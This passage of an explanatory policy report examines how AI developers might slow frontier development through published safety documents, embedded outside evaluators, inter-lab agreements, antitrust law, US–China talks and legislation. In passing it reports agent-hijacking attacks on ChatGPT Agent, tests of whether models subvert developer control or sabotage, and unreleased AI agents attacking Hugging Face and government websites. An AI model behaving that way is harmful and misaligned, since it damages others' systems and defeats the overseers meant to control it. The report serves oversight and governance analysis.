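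The practice of publishing safety documentation also spread among developers, and Anthropic was not always the source. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card in March 2023, and *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines comparable documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Even when a document is long and candid, readers may not be able to follow how a test result led to a decision to release the model.

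Anthropic's newer Risk Reports are meant to explain such decisions. According to GovAI, Anthropic uses them to assess the overall risk and the part its own models add, and to give its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic can also use them to warn that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if the company itself continues. thezvi has also found risk reports from OpenAI and sometimes Google informative, often because they embarrass the company. But he doubts anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

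Testing by outsiders has become more formal. METR once had only informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes its statement that it wanted formal arrangements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. A year later, the two companies tested each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well against jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's trained safeguards.

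Such tests can find serious faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI, the American institute's successor, found in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI could let CAISI look for such flaws without falling behind its competitors.

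### The pledge to let evaluators inside

The best-documented case of imitation began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

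Altman had other reasons to make the promise. That summer OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which alarmed the public. The attack probably created much of the pressure on him, although the specific practice he promised came from Anthropic.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

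METR is a more independent choice of evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

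OpenAI took 65 days to announce its own arrangements. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Its assessments, without prior approval but with limited redactions |
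| Apollo Research at OpenAI | For four months, whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could detect it | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | For six weeks, the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Its findings, except those on models used only inside OpenAI |
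| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* both call these arrangements pilots. Apollo has negotiated the right to say publicly what limits its work. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

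These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself admits METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

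None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and this may be the most important gap. Amodei's proposal made such checks one of the evaluators' main jobs. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

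OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to talk to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House Accord. thezvi noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

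So far, OpenAI has carried out only part of the pledge. thezvi thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect, although Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to full access. Still, Altman's promise was specific enough for critics to compare it with the terms within a day. This hurt OpenAI's reputation in a way that Google avoided when it released Bard.

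### Objections to leading by example

A developer has to stay near the frontier for other companies to care much about its example. Amodei says a company can also set an example from second place, but he admits that the race to the top works better for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi concludes that Anthropic draws other companies into both a race for safety and a race for superintelligence. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

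The safety methods Anthropic publishes might encourage rivals to speed up. In Gan's model, this speedup cancels only part of the methods' benefit, but the calculation leaves out any extra speed that comes from having one more strong competitor.

Critics also dispute what Anthropic promised about staying behind the frontier. When it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 as a rival to the best available models, some observers said the company had led them to believe it would not push the frontier forward. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, takes up the complaint that Anthropic changed course without clearly acknowledging it. Because Anthropic had published no precise commitment, people could not agree whether it had broken one, and rivals had no rule to copy.

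Even a written commitment can mislead people. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* asks whether the company benefited from people who acted on its earlier promises. If recruits, for example, join because of a promise the company later drops, the next candidates have less reason to choose an employer by its promises, and rivals feel less pressure to make similar ones.

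Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company has done. METR had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust when it reviewed one of the company's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and faced so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

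### Whether slowing down has spread

Rivals have widely copied outside testing and safety documents, and have partly copied access for evaluators. Slowing down has not spread in the same way. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 followed failures in its own systems, not another company's example. Anthropic's postponement in November looks more like imitation, since no incident prompted it and OpenAI had already paused twice. But Amodei presented it as a step towards the legislation he wants, and OpenAI did not announce a matching delay when it responded to his essay.

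This is probably in large part because delays set a company back more. A company can write a system card or give METR some desks while it continues to train its next model. A delay takes time out of the training itself, which does more harm when rivals are close behind. Delays are also harder for a job candidate to ask about. A company can give a fairly clear answer about whether it has outside evaluators, but only someone who knows the original schedule can say whether it has slowed down.

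It is also unclear what a company would have to copy, because if Toner is right about pacing, each developer may need a different delay. Axios cautioned in August that OpenAI and Anthropic might not give themselves enough time, and that market pressure would partly decide how long their efforts lasted.

Embedded evaluators could make delays easier to copy, because they could check a company's claimed delay against its training plans. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. OpenAI's four evaluators do not yet have that task. If they get it, a rival could match a delay by OpenAI with some confidence that the delay was real.

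## Agreements among developers

A developer that holds back alone has to guess whether its rivals will do the same. In an agreement, developers can promise each other to hold back, and decide in advance the test result at which everyone must stop and how each company will check that the others have stopped. The possible gain from acting together is large, since in Gan's model one lab that nearly stopped achieved only about 27% of what the same limit on all three labs would have achieved.

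*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses two proposals for a slowdown. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. In mid-2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It also said that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

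Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme with most of these parts. Testers check advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop developing similar models. Researchers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance. One company's dangerous model would therefore make the others more careful, the reverse of what happens under a competitor clause.

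### When rivals can keep a bargain

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while all three worked at OpenAI. The paper names five conditions that make cooperation among developers more likely to hold: developers trust each other (High Trust), everyone gains a lot if all are careful (Shared Upside), a careful developer loses little if the others are not (Low Exposure), a developer gains little by exploiting the others' care (Low Advantage), and everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful (Shared Downside).

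The conditions fit into one inequality. Suppose a developer thinks that its rival will hold back with probability *p*. It gets *a* if both hold back, *b* if it holds back alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race. It does better to hold back if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Trust raises *p*, and the other four conditions raise *a* and *b* or lower *c* and *d*. With the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used for the usual case for racing (*a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4, *d* = 2), racing is the better choice however much a developer trusts its rival. An agreement with a penalty of 1.5 for racing while the rival holds back would lower *c* to 2.5, and holding back would then be the better choice if *p* is above 80%. If the agreement also exposes cheating early, so that the honest developer can resume before it has lost much, *b* might rise from 0 to 1, which would lower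 the threshold to 67%.

Google and OpenAI were badly placed on nearly all five conditions in 2022. They had little trust in each other, as Google had no promise from OpenAI and some OpenAI executives reportedly feared that other companies would upstage them. Google also stood to gain more if both companies waited. It would have kept its search business undisturbed, while OpenAI would have given up the launch that made it famous and gained only more time for safety work.

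Google also risked losing search advertising, and OpenAI risked losing its one chance to be first. The advantage of launching alone looked enormous. The companies' shared downside was small, because a chatbot's false or offensive replies mostly hurt its users and its own maker.

The advantage of going first may have been smaller than it looked. Askell and colleagues warn that they assume at least a moderate reward for being first, and that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and from the market. Google launched second and was still among the leading developers in 2026. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, and the belief that the first company to offer a chatbot would win might have been one.

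An agreement in 2022 to withhold chatbots would have been easy to police, because nobody can secretly open a chatbot to the public and each company would have known at once if the other had broken its promise. A promise to train more slowly, the kind that matters for the systems of 2026, is much harder to check. A delay might also have been less useful in 2022 than in 2026. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Google's work on LaMDA did reduce false and harmful replies, but that is a more modest use of a delay.

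Some experts have restrained themselves without a binding contract. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks. It contrasts this with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. According to the article, scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. In the inequality, *c* was much smaller for the scientists at Asilomar than it is for a company that can take a competitor's customers.

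### What developers have agreed to so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's launch. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The members support safety research and develop common practices for testing models, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. This resembles the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but a member that receives such information is not required to stop anything. The Forum makes it easier for developers to be careful, but each developer still decides how fast to move.

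The next attempt was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 and signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, which is close to an admission that unilateral caution wasn't working. The statement didn't commit any company to anything. Its value was in showing each company's leaders that senior people at the others wanted a way to slow down.

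Six weeks later, in his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Companies would not have to halt training, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This is the only one of the four attempts that would limit speed, but it sets no figure or starting date. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supports a slowdown, but these leaders don't all agree on how to achieve one, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report.

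The companies did sign a document on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The signatories were Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text is one page long and asks each company for four things:

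- controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while holding their models to different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

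The accord lacks the main thing needed to end a race, a joint commitment to hold back. According to its text, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It doesn't make any company's duty depend on what the others do, require them all to stop if a test gives a certain result, or limit how fast they develop the technology. It could still help indirectly if the auditors publish comparable findings, because companies would then have better grounds to trust each other. However, a company that believes what Trump said at the signing has more reason to race. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and that there would probably be no second place.

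### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models looks very much like one.

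Felstead explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. The risk is low if each laboratory decides for itself to pause, even under public pressure, because there is no agreement. It is highest if the laboratories sign a formal contract to pause. The risk is in between if each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That arrangement is easier to defend than a formal contract to pause, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

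Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties make an agreement hold, but in court they would also prove that it existed. The legally safest agreement therefore gives a developer the least assurance that its rivals will comply.

Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any deal. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

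Legal suspicion of agreements among developers was well founded in 2022. An agreement between Google and OpenAI to keep their chatbots from the public would have prevented some misinformation, but it would also have protected Google's search business from its most serious new competitor when the Justice Department was already suing Google over its dominance in search.

### The lawsuit over the September endorsements

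On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claims that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, but trace its beginnings to the employees' statement in July.

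The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety by itself, but they object to the companies deciding to do so together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Slowing down alone, which they consider legal, is the form of caution that achieves least.

The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Public endorsements on the same day are some evidence, but the companies announced no common limit. Amodei's commitment to host outside evaluators applied only to Anthropic, and he wrote that some forms of coordination on speed would need government support. Altman's matching pledge on evaluators did not restrict what OpenAI could sell. Google kept releasing new models that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with a secret deal to slow down. But OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic postponed its next training run.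 The plaintiffs could argue that these decisions carried out an agreement, although each company gave its own reasons.

The case is still at an early stage. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other companies and take its part of the case to arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. The ruling is procedural and does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything or broke the law.

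Four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 12 November, asking a California state court to stop them from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The companies are also defending themselves against other plaintiffs, who accuse them of slowing down.

### Exemptions and government convening

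Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. To enable them, the government would not have to take part, but it would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before it began giving the public more confidence in its safety. Both can be right, because companies can admit evaluators and publish test results without restricting output, while a shared limit on training could restrict output and might therefore need a waiver.

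Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, publish guidance on when they would judge a pausing agreement by the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. Guidance would help, but as the September lawsuit shows, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue even if the agencies promised not to. A company's lawyers might therefore remain nearly as worried as before.

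Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, since a few of them already dominate much of the industry and could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

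### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Smaller developers share that suspicion. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that whoever has the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze starts would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects that companies locked out would have to sell themselves to a leader or close (WKAR).

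These companies, like the leaders, have a commercial interest in the answer. But their objection also applies to a slowdown short of a complete freeze. If every developer worked at half its normal speed, a company six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leaders' present level. An apparently equal limit would therefore double the time it spends selling an inferior product.

One way to answer the complaint about fairness is to limit only the most capable models. If the leaders went at half speed and Bellamy's institute continued at full speed, the institute would catch up in a year. But this creates the problem that Anthropic worries about, in which a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up. A compromise would let smaller companies advance freely up to the leaders' level and then apply the same safety tests to everyone. Since small developers can least afford such tests,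 the agreement would also have to include funding for them or provide them at low cost.

An agreement also has to include every developer that is close to the dangerous capability, even those with the least to gain from joining. By late 2022 Anthropic and Character.AI had chatbots too, so a deal between Google and OpenAI alone would have delayed public access only until one of those two launched theirs.

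### The objection about China

That requirement is hardest to meet across borders. Trump wrote that the only one happy about an American slowdown "is China". In August, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that a federal AI regulator would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune (2026)).

Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama, replies that the United States should negotiate with China. She wants both countries to stop training and releasing new models until they can ensure that AI will not escape human control. Amodei would start with companies in democratic countries and then seek a wider agreement. He writes that any deal with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not put the other side in mortal military danger.

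Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research would greatly reduce the risk, and he estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months. An agreement among American companies alone could therefore use up the whole lead and still provide less time than he wants. It could provide more time if Chinese progress also slowed, which is why his plan includes strict limits on AI chip exports.

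Those limits may make the wider agreement harder to reach. Chinese state media saw the September proposal as a response to Chinese competition, and *China Daily* called it a "club" that had drafted its rules before announcing who was invited. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

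### Where talks between the two governments stand

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about the speed of development. In late September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The next exchange was due in November.

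Before that month's summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Shared testing methods could one day provide a common trigger for a pause. The incident warnings might help build trust, but they rely on each government reporting its own failures, so they can't be used to detect cheating.

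Xi told Trump on 19 November that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

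The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also reports him saying that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

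## Laws that bind every developer

In December 2022 Google could control only its own releases. A law could have set the same condition for OpenAI, which was ready to ship first. If every developer has to pass the same test, people can't get a withheld product from a less careful rival, so waiting prevents most of the harm. A company that waits also loses few customers, because its competitors are waiting too. Unlike an agreement between developers, a law doesn't depend on trust, and it covers companies that would never have signed an agreement.

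Legislators, though, have to describe a technology that changes within months, and they can enforce the law only on companies under their jurisdiction.

### What the law required in 2022

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, neither US federal law nor EU law required developers to test a chatbot for safety before releasing it. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time. Three years later, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had still not passed a law requiring commercial AI developers to carry out safety tests.

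Some general laws treated Google and OpenAI alike. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company that handles the personal data of people in Europe. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used it to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. That June, Google postponed Bard's EU launch after Ireland's regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU in July. The GDPR therefore held back both chatbots, regardless of which company had been more cautious. But a chatbot that handled personal data lawfully could still have written spam or invented scientific facts.

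A stricter release rule would have been hard to justify for systems of that capability. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and opposed licences or audits for models below a high threshold. OpenAI had a product to protect, but Google's list of LaMDA's faults (false statements, bias and hateful speech) supports OpenAI's view. If a regulator had required a chatbot's claims to be as well supported as a person's, LaMDA would have failed, and ChatGPT, which couldn't look anything up, would probably have failed too. Such a rule might have kept both off the market for years.

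Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the serious risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the same problem but warns that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk. He recommends starting with rough standards and revising them often.

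A disclosure rule would have been easier to defend in 2022. Google had already published LaMDA's scores for safety and accuracy. If the rule had required OpenAI to publish comparable scores for ChatGPT, users could have compared the two chatbots. OpenAI would have lost little time, and the race would probably have started anyway.

Today's laws for the most advanced models would not have covered LaMDA either. Its first stage of training took about 3.55 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. California's and New York's laws start at 10²⁶, about 280 times as many, and the EU's stricter rules normally start at 10²⁵, about 28 times as many. Only the EU's basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data, would have applied to LaMDA, because the European Commission generally treats a language model as "general-purpose" above 10²³ operations. GPT-3 took slightly less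 computation than LaMDA, and OpenAI has not published a figure for the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT.

### What present laws can stop

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law sets no safety standard for models. But a developer that breaks its own plan faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so SB 53 gives some legal force to voluntary promises.

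That force depends on what the company promised. A developer whose plan contains a competitor clause can use it and still be following the plan. The developer can also rewrite the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. $1 million is a small sum to a company like Anthropic, which investors value at more than a trillion dollars.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version legislators first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, adds outside audits. An auditor can reveal that a company has ignored its own plan, which may embarrass the company into waiting, but the auditor has no power to hold back the model. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, and since June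 2026 he has argued that the United States needs more than transparency.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model itself and fining the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also require any developer that sells in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model there.

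| Law | Main requirement | Can it stop a release? | Can it slow training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plan and incident reports | Only by fining a developer that breaks its own plan | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, from January 2027 | No direct power | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside audits | No direct power | No |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and security | Yes, within the EU | Only indirectly, by putting European sales at risk |

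None of these laws limits how fast developers can build AI. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold.

The attacks of summer 2026 happened in that earlier stage. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites had not been released. Their developers were still building and testing them, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. LaMDA did little harm while Google kept it inside the company, but a model that can break into other organisations' computers may be dangerous before its release.

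The US government has also restricted AI models without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. The government also dealt with each company separately and published no standard for other developers to follow.

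### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would reach training and internal use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article hostile to him, lists his five principles in detail:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they trained it or used it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
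- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would come from the government or from organisations it licensed.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching safety and security, even if they posed no imminent danger.

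The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, a developer that waits *W* days to use it loses (*k* − 1)*W* days of progress at the old speed. The table compares Amodei's proposal with a stricter one from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose work Gan used. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

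| Research speed with the new model | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | 9-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 12 days | 18 days | 54 days |
| 2 times | 60 days | 90 days | 270 days |
| 5 times | 240 days | 360 days | 1,080 days |

A wait therefore has a larger effect the more AI speeds up research. As the AI Futures Project observes, people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose such a rule. With a nine-month wait, the public would also often get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society more time to respond.

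Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short. Common Dreams quotes him saying that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The arithmetic partly supports him, because a company that trained a better model every six months and waited 90 days each time would still use its newest model for half of the year. Each new model could also be a larger step than the last. Regulators would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a developer could avoid the wait by making many small upgrades.

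### Limits on computing power and on risk

The AI Futures Project published its plan in the week after the employees' statement of July 2026. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could not train new models, though they could stockpile training data beforehand and keep making existing models cheaper to run.

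Another option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. To stop companies from disguising ordinary research as safety work, the government would make them publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would then pay for all of that work while its rivals benefited from it. But researchers might avoid testing their best methods on the company's real systems, because competitors could then copy them.

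Gan's model gives a rough idea of the benefit. Limiting all three labs to 5% of their computing power for capabilities research cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. That makes the effective limit 10%, at which the probability in Gan's model is 52%. But Gan's labs spend only 5% on safety, so the plan's larger share might bring the probability below both figures.

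The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a rule that limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government might cap each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe at 1% per month. In the group's worked example, from which Gan took the 75% figure, the rule might reduce the risk of AI irreversibly seizing power to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

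This is a very high risk for a government to permit. The group itself contrasts it with aviation, where regulators allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A monthly limit can also allow more total risk when development slows down. If three companies each took an independent 1% risk every month, the total risk would be about 42% after 18 months and about 66% after three years. To prevent this increase, the permitted monthly risk would have to fall as the period got longer.

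### OpenAI's limits and a proposed ban

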